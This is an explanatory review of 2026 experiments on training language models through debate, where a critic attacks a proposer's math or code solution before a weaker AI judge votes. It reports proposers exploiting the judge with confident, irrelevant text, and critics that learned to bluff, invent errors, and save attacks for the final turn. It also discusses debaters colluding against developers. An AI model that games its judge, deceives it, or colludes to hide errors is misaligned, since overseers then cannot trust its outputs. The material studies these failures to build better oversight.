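The model that plays both roles is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. Both debaters can reason privately before they write, and the judge sees only what they write. The answers to the problems are known, but the team uses them only to measure accuracy, so the debaters' rewards come entirely from the judge.

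### What each side earns

The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic receives 1 − r. The vote share is a rough substitute for a probability. If the judge would side with the proposer 75% of the time, the proposer's share of eight votes will typically differ from 0.75 by about 0.15. The vote share can also overstate the judge's confidence, because a judge that is only 60% sure the proposer is right, but sides with it every time, gives it all eight votes.

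In debates with several turns, the algorithm picks one turn at random to train. It generates the earlier turns once, generates several versions of the chosen turn, and completes the debate from each. Suppose the chosen turn is the critic's, and four critiques of one solution leave the proposer with 8, 8, 6 and 2 votes. The critic's rewards are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, which average 0.25, so the algorithm makes the last critique more likely and the first two less likely.

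If the reward is p1 − p2 and both debaters defend the falsehood F, a debater who exposes its flaw earns nothing. With a proposer and a critic, a critic who lowers the judge's probability for F from 0.6 to 0.1, the ratings used in earlier examples, raises its own reward from 0.4 to 0.9. When the model answers F 99% of the time, almost every debate gives the critic a chance to learn to expose F, whereas two debaters give different answers in only about one debate in fifty.

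The proposer benefits too. Suppose the critic can lower the judge's probability for F to 0.1, but for the true answer T only from 0.8 to 0.7. The proposer then earns 0.6 more by answering T than F, instead of 0.2 more. If it answers T with probability q, the gradient on its choice of answer becomes 0.6q(1 − q), three times as large as before. The gradient still shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

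### Measuring whether the judge is still useful

A rising reward could mean that the proposer is getting better at mathematics or better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects and FP the number it accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

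Accuracy can hide a failing judge when most answers are correct. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has an MCC of 0.58. If it later accepts 74 of the correct ones and 23 of the wrong ones, it is right 76% of the time, but its MCC drops to 0.17. The share of solutions it accepts rises from 80% to 97%, so the proposer's reward goes up as the judge gets worse.

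### Debate compared with the judge alone

The team trained a baseline proposer against the same judge with no critic. They trained another proposer with rewards based on the known answers, to serve as a ceiling. They measured accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Stays level |
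| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | Stays level |

Debate therefore gained 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the baseline and the ceiling, or about 45%. This improvement is modest, and the team acknowledges that their statistical comparison is overconfident. They treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, although an easy problem tends to produce several successes at once.

Comparing peak accuracies understates the practical advantage of debate, because the difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy soon began to fall while the judge's approval kept rising, and the judge's MCC declined. With a critic, the MCC held up and accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer could stop the run without a critic at its 72.6% peak only by checking its accuracy against known answers. Where there are no known answers, the developer could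 not tell from the reward that accuracy had started to fall.

The transcripts suggest that the baseline went wrong because the proposer came to rely on unjustified shortcuts, confident language and text unrelated to the mathematics, while the judge's evaluations became superficial. One of the proposer's habits appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Proposers trained with a critic still took shortcuts but did not develop the same habits. Kenton and colleagues suggest that accuracy peaked higher with debate because the judge remained informative for longer, which left more time to learn mathematics. They do not know why accuracy then levelled off below the ceiling.

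When the baseline trained on only a fifth of the problems, its reward on those problems rose faster, but its accuracy on new problems was lower. Its ability to win the judge's approval still carried over to new problems fairly well. The team attributes this to the judge's weaknesses being similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few exploitable problems could teach a model habits that it uses across problems.

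In another trial without a critic, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the one it preferred, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. This resembles Kosoy's proposal that the judge pick the more likely answer, but without arguments. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The trial was preliminary, but it suggests that seeing two answers side by side does not protect a judge from exploitation if nobody points out their errors.

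The critic also had to learn, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will eventually find flaws in it, however intelligent the source is. Runs that permitted draws also did no better than the baseline.

### Checking for progress and cycles

When one model plays both sides, a steady win rate can mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally. The team therefore tested each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40% of training, and its accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same point. The critic stopped improving after about 25%.

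Google DeepMind saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared, but it compared only versions 5% of a training run apart and could have missed a slower cycle. The reward also makes the feared cycle less likely, because the critic keeps attacking even when the proposer is honest.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In the main runs, the judge could often work through a problem itself. To see how debate performs when the judge can't, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. They compared a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

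The judge's performance held up best with the rebuttal and worst with the solution alone, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the normal runs. The team concludes that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge also slows learning.

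The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. This supports the idea behind debate, since the extra argument helped only the weakened judge, which needed it. But the arguments were disappointing. With the weakened judge, critics mostly bluffed, and proposers replied with accusations and heavy emphasis. The judge's short evaluations still focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. The improvement may have come partly from the proposer having to write a solution that would hold up in the exchange.

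### The reward prevails over the instructions

Under the standard instructions, the critic's first duty was to the truth. It had to explain the decisive error in a wrong solution and confirm a correct one. Under an alternative version, it had to argue against the solution and, if it could find no error, direct the judge to the part most worth checking. With both versions, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

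The formula explains why. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge would give it all eight votes if the critic confirmed it. The critic earns 0 for confirming it, but 0.125 if it complains about an ambiguity in the problem's wording and changes one vote. In the actual runs, such objections occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority, so most would have earned nothing if the critic had received 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise. Grading by vote share gives the critic useful feedback on a valid objection that convinces the judge only some of the time, but it also rewards petty objections.

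Training with this reward could also override bad instructions. In one experiment, the team told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily, but training raised its accuracy to a peak similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. This happened even without a critic, so the effect did not depend on debate. Apparently, a correct solution was the easiest way to win the judge's approval.

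The critic had no such incentive to improve. When the team told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer still learned to solve problems correctly, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting many of them. Peak accuracy was about the same as usual, although the judge performed worse. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a mild test. A model that had learned a hidden tendency to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

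### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may argue against correct answers, and compare it to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts. After training, a user receives only the proposer's first answer, and the critique and any rebuttal are used only to improve the reward. An objection will usually be more effective if the solution really is flawed, so the objections of a critic who always attacks should still count most against wrong answers.

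This works as long as true objections lower r by more than false ones. If the critic can always lower r to 0.1 for a wrong answer but only to 0.7 for a correct one, the proposer loses a little reward to dishonest objections when it is right, but still gets more than it would for a wrong answer. If the critic can lower r to 0.1 for both, the proposer gets the same reward for either answer and has no reason to be right.

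The argument is less convincing on honesty. The team used the same network for both roles, so the model that answers users has also practiced inventing objections. The team wants accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for exploiting flaws during training may become generally willing to exploit them. By the same logic, rewarding the critic for bluffing could affect the model's behavior as a proposer. The team did not test for this and lists the effect of debate training on deception as future work. Separate networks would avoid sharing the habit directly but would need twice the memory.

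Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. If the two debaters were already willing to cooperate against their developers, the critic could stay silent about an error. The team hopes to start with a model that does not collude and keep it that way through training. The constant-sum reward helps because a critic that stays silent about an error gives up reward.

### The word limit is part of the reward

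The formula 1 − r did not work on its own. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic learned to sway the judge with long, forceful text. It soon won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If every solution to a problem gets zero votes, the proposer's rewards are all 0 and it has no training signal. Even when a solution occasionally gets a vote, the vote may have little to do with whether the solution is correct.

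The critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can adapt its attack to the solution. The proposer has to prepare for every possible attack because it gets no rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this advantage, since it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution. But an advantage gained because the judge favors long text does not reward correct solutions.

They therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a word limit, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Suppose a critique within the limit leaves the proposer with six votes out of eight and one over the limit leaves it with two. Before any penalty, the critic earns 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so the penalty must be more than 0.5 for the shorter critique to earn the higher reward. A penalty above 1 would always be enough, because no critique can gain more than that. When the critic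 exceeds the limit, the two rewards no longer add up to 1, so the scheme is not constant-sum in those cases.

Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words produced similar training and peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The team did not establish how much longer critiques could safely be, which presumably depends on the judge.

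A short critique can be enough when the error is in one place. In one debate under the 100-word limit, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the bound could be reached. The critic pointed out that, at the bound, the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge checked this and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic said that a correct solution mishandled a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

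A word limit that stops the critic from rambling also stops it from explaining errors that need a longer explanation. The proposer could then learn to make such errors. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and would prefer a stronger judge or better rules to a word limit. Other critics, trained in 2026 by Wells and colleagues and by Gould and colleagues, also learned to exploit their judges.

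### Paying the critic to tell the truth

If 1 − r rewards false objections, a developer might prefer to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. This requires known answers, so it could not be used where debate is most needed, but it shows what a critic can learn. The team froze a set of solutions and trained only the critic, using two different rewards:

- In the first version, the critic earned a reward for correctly stating whether the solution was right.
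- In the second, it earned a reward if the judge reached the right verdict after reading the critique.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well under the first reward but improved only slowly under the second. It could evidently recognize many errors that it could not get the judge to accept. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide clear feedback, or it may have changed its initial assessments too little.

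The slow progress is a problem for any reward based on a judge's verdict, because the truth can be hard to communicate even after a designer removes the incentive to lie. The critic's task was also broader in the second version, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Under 1 − r, the critic only has to attack, which is easier to learn but gives it no practice in reassuring a judge who doubts a correct answer.

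### Final answers in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. This made the judge's job harder than it is in the theory of debate, where much of the appeal is that checking one disputed step is easier than solving the whole problem. Under this scoring, if the critic finds a real error, the judge still has to decide whether it changes the answer, and may have to solve the problem to find out.

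Mathematics also gives the judge something definite to check. A judge may find it much harder to distinguish a sound objection from a persuasive one when the question is about writing quality or research strategy. The team suggests testing debate on such tasks by training with small models and using a much stronger judge, kept out of training, to estimate the true quality. That would show whether the small judge's verdicts had diverged from the stronger judge's, but both might share the same mistakes. The experiments also differ from the intended use because the judge and debaters came from the same family of models, whereas people supervising a system far more capable than themselves may make different kinds of errors.

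Carro and colleagues credit these runs with the first evidence that debate training reduces judge exploitation, compared with training on an AI judge's verdicts alone. Their own experiments involved no training, but they are relevant to the use of eight votes from one judge. Averaging repeated votes reduces random variation but not systematic error. Combining the verdicts of several human judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges' verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels. When panels of similar models discussed the case, a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than an incorrect minority was corrected.

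The theoretical paper *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that learning can be worse when debaters compete than when they cooperate, and that small errors in the verifier's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy. The first result would favor a shared reward over r and 1 − r, but Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards because the debaters might jointly support a falsehood, and that risk remains. Some designs may avoid the second problem, since the DeepMind runs show that learning can succeed with an unreliable judge, at least on mathematics and with short critiques.

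## Critics that win with false objections

Google DeepMind needed a tight word limit to keep the critic from overpowering the judge. In their mathematics runs, Wells and colleagues let the proposer and critic write more. Their critic learned to defeat correct solutions with unfounded objections, but the proposer's solutions still became more accurate.

### A critic that condemns every solution

Wells and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, for both roles. They tried two judges, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and an untrained copy of the debaters' model. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition questions. Each piece of writing could be up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) long, several times the limit Google DeepMind set for its critics. Wells and colleagues compared four arrangements.

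| Arrangement | What the debaters write | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Solution | Judge |
| Two-turn debate | Solution, critique | Judge |
| Four-turn debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal, final critique | Judge |
| Known answers | Solution | Answer key |

Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 questions, 512 in all. For each question, the algorithm compared the eight proposers with each other and the eight critics with each other. Separating the roles matters when one wins more often. Suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and the critic wins six of the eight debates. The proposers average −0.5, so the two that won score 1.5 above their average and the six that lost score 0.5 below it. If the algorithm pooled both roles, the average would be 0, and the algorithm would discourage a decent solution just because proposers usually lose.

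The comparison between critics is noisier, because each of the eight critiques attacks a different solution. A critic wins more easily when the solution it attacks is wrong, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever it wrote, including baseless complaints. Google DeepMind avoided this by sampling several critiques of the same solution. Its critics still learned petty objections, so the noise explains at most part of this behavior.

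Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both forms of debate led to final accuracy between that of the judge alone and that of the known answers, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With the stronger judge, the four accuracy curves were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognize correct solutions almost perfectly at the start and needed little help from a critic.

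In the four-turn debates with the weaker judge, however, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn version, it also learned to approve the solution at first and attack it only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

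These results come from a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences in accuracy. Wells and colleagues say they hoped for a positive result and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters had nearly mastered these problems before training, and that the cap on their reasoning weakened them artificially. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to work within the cap. The critic's behavior is better supported, since it appeared with both judges and resembles what Google DeepMind saw without a word limit.

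### How solutions can improve while the judge gets worse

A judge that rejects nearly everything can still be useful for training the proposer if it rejects correct solutions slightly less often than wrong ones. The algorithm uses only differences within a group, so the overall rejection rate cancels out.

The rejection rates in the following example are invented. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if its solution is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. Four of the eight solutions to each question are correct.

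| Stage | Rejection rate, correct solutions | Rejection rate, wrong solutions | Average advantage of a correct solution | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | Groups of eight with no training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 60% | 0.50 | 69% | 2% |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 80% | 9% |
| Late | 90% | 98% | 0.08 | 83% | 61% |

The judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 54%, barely above chance. But a correct solution still earns more on average than a wrong one, and the few solutions the judge accepts are more likely to be correct than before. If the judge accepts one solution out of eight, that solution scores 0.875 above the average and the others score 0.125 below it. The accepted solution is correct more than four times out of five, so the update usually favors a correct solution.

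Learning slows in the late stage because the judge rejects all eight solutions in about six out of ten groups. These groups give the proposer no learning signal, and they give the critic none either, since it has won all eight debates. A critic that has learned to win with false objections therefore receives little correction.

A correct solution loses its advantage if the critic becomes as successful against correct solutions as against incorrect ones. That may be why accuracy collapsed in those early Google DeepMind runs. Wells and colleagues may have stopped before their critic reached that point, or their judge may have stayed just independent enough to prevent the collapse. Results from one seed are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

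Some researchers suggest that a failing judge may be tolerable if developers care only about the solutions. That is true while the solutions keep their advantage, but a developer without known answers could not measure that advantage. A falling reward looks the same whether the critic is finding real errors or raising false objections.

### Two causes and two repairs

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, and nothing rewards it for being honest. It also has the last word in both the two-turn and four-turn debates. Wells and colleagues expect these rules to produce the same behavior with other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues go further and say that, with current models and rules, debate training probably produces judge exploitation unless the designer restricts the players.

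One possible fix is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is unfounded. Suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and a false objection to a correct solution succeeds 90% of the time. The critic expects 0.8 from objecting and −1 from admitting that the solution is correct, a difference of 1.8. If the proposer exposes one in five false objections, the penalty must exceed 9 to give the critic a higher expected reward for admitting that the solution is correct than for objecting.

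A penalty that large is dangerous if it also falls on honest critics. The proposer has an incentive to call true objections unfounded, and the judge has to decide whether they are. If the judge agrees with the proposer one time in five here too, the penalty deters true objections as strongly as false ones. The penalty therefore needs a judge that can tell true objections from false ones, and the judge in these runs often could not.

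The other repair would have both debaters write their closing statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last attack to everything the proposer had said. But it could still hold back its main objection until the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer answer it. A rule that the judge must ignore new objections at that stage would help, if the judge followed it.

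Another possible repair is to give the proposer the last word, though the rebuttals Google DeepMind tested helped only a weakened judge. Wells and colleagues do not know whether such repairs would together make the rules robust or whether each would only lead to a subtler failure. They have since begun testing changes to the game, including debates that compare two solutions.

### Making the critic name an answer

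A critic that only attacks has no position of its own to lose. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tests a way to change this in a new version of the 2018 digit experiment. An AI names the class of an image, and it and an opponent then choose which four of the image's 36 cells a weak judge will see. The players find their moves by search, but the judge learns from the debates. The experiment compares three rules for the opponent:

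- **Pure critic:** it tries to lower the judge's rating of the class that the first AI named.
- **Early rival:** it names a class of its own straight after the first AI, and the judge's ratings of the two classes determine the reward.
- **Late rival:** it names its class only after the judge has seen all four cells.

Under the early-rival rule, the opponent can name the same class as the first AI. The reward is then zero whichever cells the players reveal, as also happens with p1 − p2. The results below are for handwritten digits, with two cells revealed by each player and a judge that does not see the named classes.

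| Rule for the opponent | Judge identifies the digit | First AI names the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure critic | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Early rival | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Late rival | 87.8% | 88.1% |

A judge shown random cells identifies 60.6% of the digits, so the players' choice of cells under the early-rival rule gave the judge no useful information. The first AI still chose its answer as well as it did under any other rule, because copying removed the incentive to show useful evidence but not the incentive to answer well.

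The source recommends the late-rival rule because the opponent has to commit to an answer and cannot make the reward zero in advance. In its digit experiments, however, the pure critic did better on both measures. This toy setting can hardly test the rule's purpose, because the opponent can only reveal real parts of the image, which may be misleading, whereas a language model can invent an error. It is still unknown whether having to name a better answer would discourage a model from doing so.

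### Imitating training by selection

Training runs are expensive, and a critic's behavior depends on many details of the training algorithm. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment wanted a cheaper way to learn what each part of a debate contributes. They generated a large pool of solutions and critiques, then calculated which ones a proposer and a critic would use if each could pick the best of several attempts.

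For each question, the procedure has five steps:

1. A model writes 50 solutions, and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. The critic draws m critiques of a solution and uses the one that leaves the lowest score. The average result over all such draws is the solution's value.
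4. The proposer draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
5. The known answers show how often the kept solution is correct.

No new sampling is necessary to change n or m. If the N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the one with rank k is the best of n draws with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ.

Out of 50 solutions, the proposer keeps the top one 2% of the time when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Raising n simulates more training for the proposer, and raising m does the same for the critic.

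An invented example with four critiques per solution shows what a stronger critic could add. The wrong solution F scores 0.9 after each of the three critiques that miss its flaw and 0.1 after the one that finds it. The correct solution T scores 0.7 after each of two critiques and 0.6 after each of the other two.

| Critic | Value of T | Value of F |
|---|---|---|
| Uses any critique (m = 1) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
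| Uses the better of two (m = 2) | 0.625 | 0.55 |

The proposer prefers F when the critic is careless, but switches to T once the critic chooses between two attempts. If real questions were like this one, training the critic would be well worth the effort.

### What a critique added

As on the programming problems described earlier, a critique also gave protection on miniF2F, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose software can check the proof. The judge again approved fewer solutions, and the selected ones were more often correct.

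A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programs and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where it led the judge to approve wrong proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as a whole debate would take. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

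Optimizing either the critic or the rebuttal, by contrast, made essentially no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. The result held for several debater and judge models, and for another 30 questions that the group picked at random rather than for their difficulty. It also held on programming problems when the judge could reason before giving its verdict.

The effect of a stronger critic varied by problem, which the averages don't show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten main programming problems because the strongest critiques included an input on which the program fails. On another problem, no critique included such an input, and choosing the most damaging critique lowered accuracy.

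One successful critique correctly rejected a program but relied on a wrong calculation. The program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network, and it used a formula guessed from a single example. A weak critique contained no counterexample and left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong one tested a network with a center and two neighbors, where the formula gives 6, claimed that the correct value is 4, and brought the score down to 0. The correct value is 5, because it takes one move to reach a neighbor and then four on average to get from there to the other. The formula does fail on this network, but the judge did not notice the critic's error. The same mistake on an input where the program was right would have produced a convincing false objection.

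### Averaging over critiques or choosing the worst

The failure to find a benefit from optimized critics is only weak evidence that there is none, because Arcadia Alignment concludes that its method cannot detect small benefits. A stronger critic can help only if it changes the order of the solutions, which takes a lot of selection. But as selection increases, the result depends on fewer critiques from the pool and becomes noisier. The group also suggests that its questions may have been too easy, or that the critic would matter more once the proposer had learned to exploit the debate. Enlarging the pools is expensive. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, a single question took more than 50,000 model calls and about $500.

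Extra critiques can make a solution's score more reliable through averaging, or they can give the critic a more damaging attack to choose. A follow-up analysis posted under the results separates these effects. It found that averaging had a large effect and that choosing the most damaging critique had very little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Another invented case shows why averaging critiques can help so much. F scores 0.1 when a critic finds its flaw, which happens half the time, and 0.9 otherwise, while T always scores 0.6. After one critique, F scores higher than T half the time. Averaging the scores from ten critiques reduces this to 17%, even though no critic has learned anything or tried harder to win.

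Even the "unoptimized" critic in step 3 benefits from averaging over 50 critiques, whereas each solution in an ordinary training run might get just one. Part of the adversary's apparent value in the original comparison may therefore be available to any developer who generates several critiques per solution.

The image experiment supports the same conclusion. When the judge had no training on debates, an AI working alone became less accurate as it searched harder for persuasive cells, with losses between 3.1% and 22.8% on six sets of images. With an opponent, accuracy stayed flat, never rising more than 2.9% above what the AI achieved when it couldn't search and its choice amounted to averaging the judge's ratings over random cells. The opponent mostly prevented the AI from exploiting the judge and gave the judge little extra help.

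### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Their debates with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, so they call it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. This result is weaker evidence than their main runs because they report it in one sentence, without figures.

The two findings may both be right, because the studies differ in several ways:

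- **Pressure on the proposer.** Google DeepMind trained its proposer over many steps. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of at most 20 solutions that the model would have written anyway.
- **Critiques per solution.** Arcadia Alignment averaged over 50. In Google DeepMind's main runs, each solution met a single critique when the proposer was learning.
- **Private reasoning.** Unlike Google DeepMind, Arcadia Alignment turned this off to save money, so its critics often listed several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, by which time the judge had grown suspicious.
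- **Tasks.** One study used mathematics problems with a final answer, and the other used programs, puzzles and formal proofs.

The pressure on the proposer is probably the most important of these. A fixed critic and a fixed judge are together a fixed source of reward, which a proposer may learn to exploit in a long training run, even if the critic could be good enough for a short one. Selection from 50 solutions cannot show this because, as Wells and colleagues point out, it only brings out behavior that the model already shows fairly often, while training can gradually build up behavior that was almost absent at first. Selection also treats every question separately, so it misses any trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on the rest.

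The models matter too. Elasky and colleagues, whose critics were also untrained, found a benefit in three of five pairings of debater and judge.

Training the critic risks teaching it the judge's blind spots, a problem the selection experiments would mostly not reveal. In the runs of Wells and colleagues, training produced harsh, baseless critiques, and an untrained critic would have had no chance to learn that they work. But if a developer keeps the critic fixed, the proposer may learn the critic's blind spots.

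Choosing between them would require two long training runs with the same proposer and the same problems, one against a fixed critic and one against a critic that learns, with the same number of critiques per solution. Wells and colleagues say they most want to add a comparison with a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment plans to check its selection method against full training runs.

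## Rewards when the critic may agree

The critics in the 2026 training runs earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, so they had nothing to gain by admitting that one was correct. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an alternative in which the critic reads the proposer's answer and agrees or disagrees before the arguing starts. Neither debater can change sides afterwards. If the critic disagrees, one debater gains and the other loses. If it agrees, neither gets anything when the answer is correct, and both lose when it is wrong.

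They sketched this reward in a reply to a reader and didn't specify amounts. If each gain or loss is 1, the rewards are as follows, with the proposer's reward listed first.

| | Critic agrees | Critic disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Answer is wrong | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |

If the judge is always right, the critic does best by being honest. It gets 0 for agreeing with a correct answer and −1 for disputing it, and +1 for disputing a wrong answer and −1 for agreeing with it. When the critic is honest, the proposer gets 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With rewards of r and 1 − r, a critic facing such a judge gets the same reward whatever it says.

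### When honest agreement pays

A critic is rarely certain whether the answer is correct. If it assigns probability k to the answer being correct, its expected reward is −(1 − k) for agreeing and 1 − 2k for disagreeing, so agreeing is better only when k is above two thirds. At k = 0.6, the critic does better by disagreeing, even though the answer is more likely correct than not, because its expected reward is −0.2 instead of −0.4. A larger shared loss raises the threshold for agreeing. If the shared loss is 3, k has to be above 0.8.

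The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it rejects the answer with probability a if the critic disagrees and with probability b if the critic agrees. Disagreeing then earns 2a − 1 and agreeing earns −b, so agreement pays when

a < (1 − b)/2.

This would remove the incentive for the petty objections that Google DeepMind's critic learned. Under 1 − r, an objection that wins only one vote in eight still earns a positive reward. Here it earns −0.75, compared with 0 for agreeing if the judge would then accept the answer. But a critic still earns 0.8 from false objections that succeed 90% of the time.

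The same threshold discourages some true objections. Suppose the critic has found a real flaw, but the judge would accept its explanation only 30% of the time, and would reject the answer 10% of the time if the critic agreed. Disagreeing earns −0.4 and agreeing earns −0.1, so the critic does better by approving the wrong answer. Under 1 − r, disagreeing would earn 0.3 and agreeing 0.1, so it would do better by reporting the flaw.

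The proposer also has an incentive to attract mistaken objections. A correct answer earns it 0 if the critic agrees, but +1 if the critic disputes it and fails. When the algorithm compares several correct solutions to one problem, it will favor those that drew a mistaken objection, so the proposer might learn to write correct solutions that look wrong. Rewarding both debaters slightly for agreeing on a correct answer would weaken this incentive, but it would also reward them for agreeing on any false answer the judge believed.

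### What a critic's opinion is worth to the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested the debate format but not the reward. In their experiments, a stronger model proposed and criticized answers, a weaker one judged them, and no model was trained. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, and olympiad mathematics, which they added in June 2026. For comparison, the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the proposer's defense of it. In the second case the proposer is a single adviser who always argues for its own answer, which makes it a fairer baseline than the advisers in the assigned-answer studies.

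They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. For one kind of verdict, such as "correct", F1 is

2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of such cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. It penalizes a judge that simply approves everything. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

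| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Single adviser | Debate | Accuracy gain over adviser, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
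| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Debate beat the single adviser in the first five rows, and the differences in the last three could be due to chance. In the fifth row, though, the adviser made the judge worse than it was with the answer alone, and debate only brought it back to that level. The answer alone is the baseline that matters for choosing a training reward, and debate beat it by about 0.05 or more in only four rows.

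Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the first three rows, Elasky and colleagues found that debate cut the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with the adviser, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program reported that this was impossible only if s was below n, although the smallest achievable sum is 2n − 1. On its own, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic then offered the case n = 3, s = 3, where the smallest sum is 5, and the judge checked it and changed its verdict.

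Opus 4.5 had the opposite weakness. It tended to reject correct answers when it judged alone. Adding the critic's opening statement raised Opus's approval of correct answers by 33.3 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.5. This is the study's best evidence for letting a critic agree, because a critic rewarded only for rejections would have had no reason to reassure the judge.

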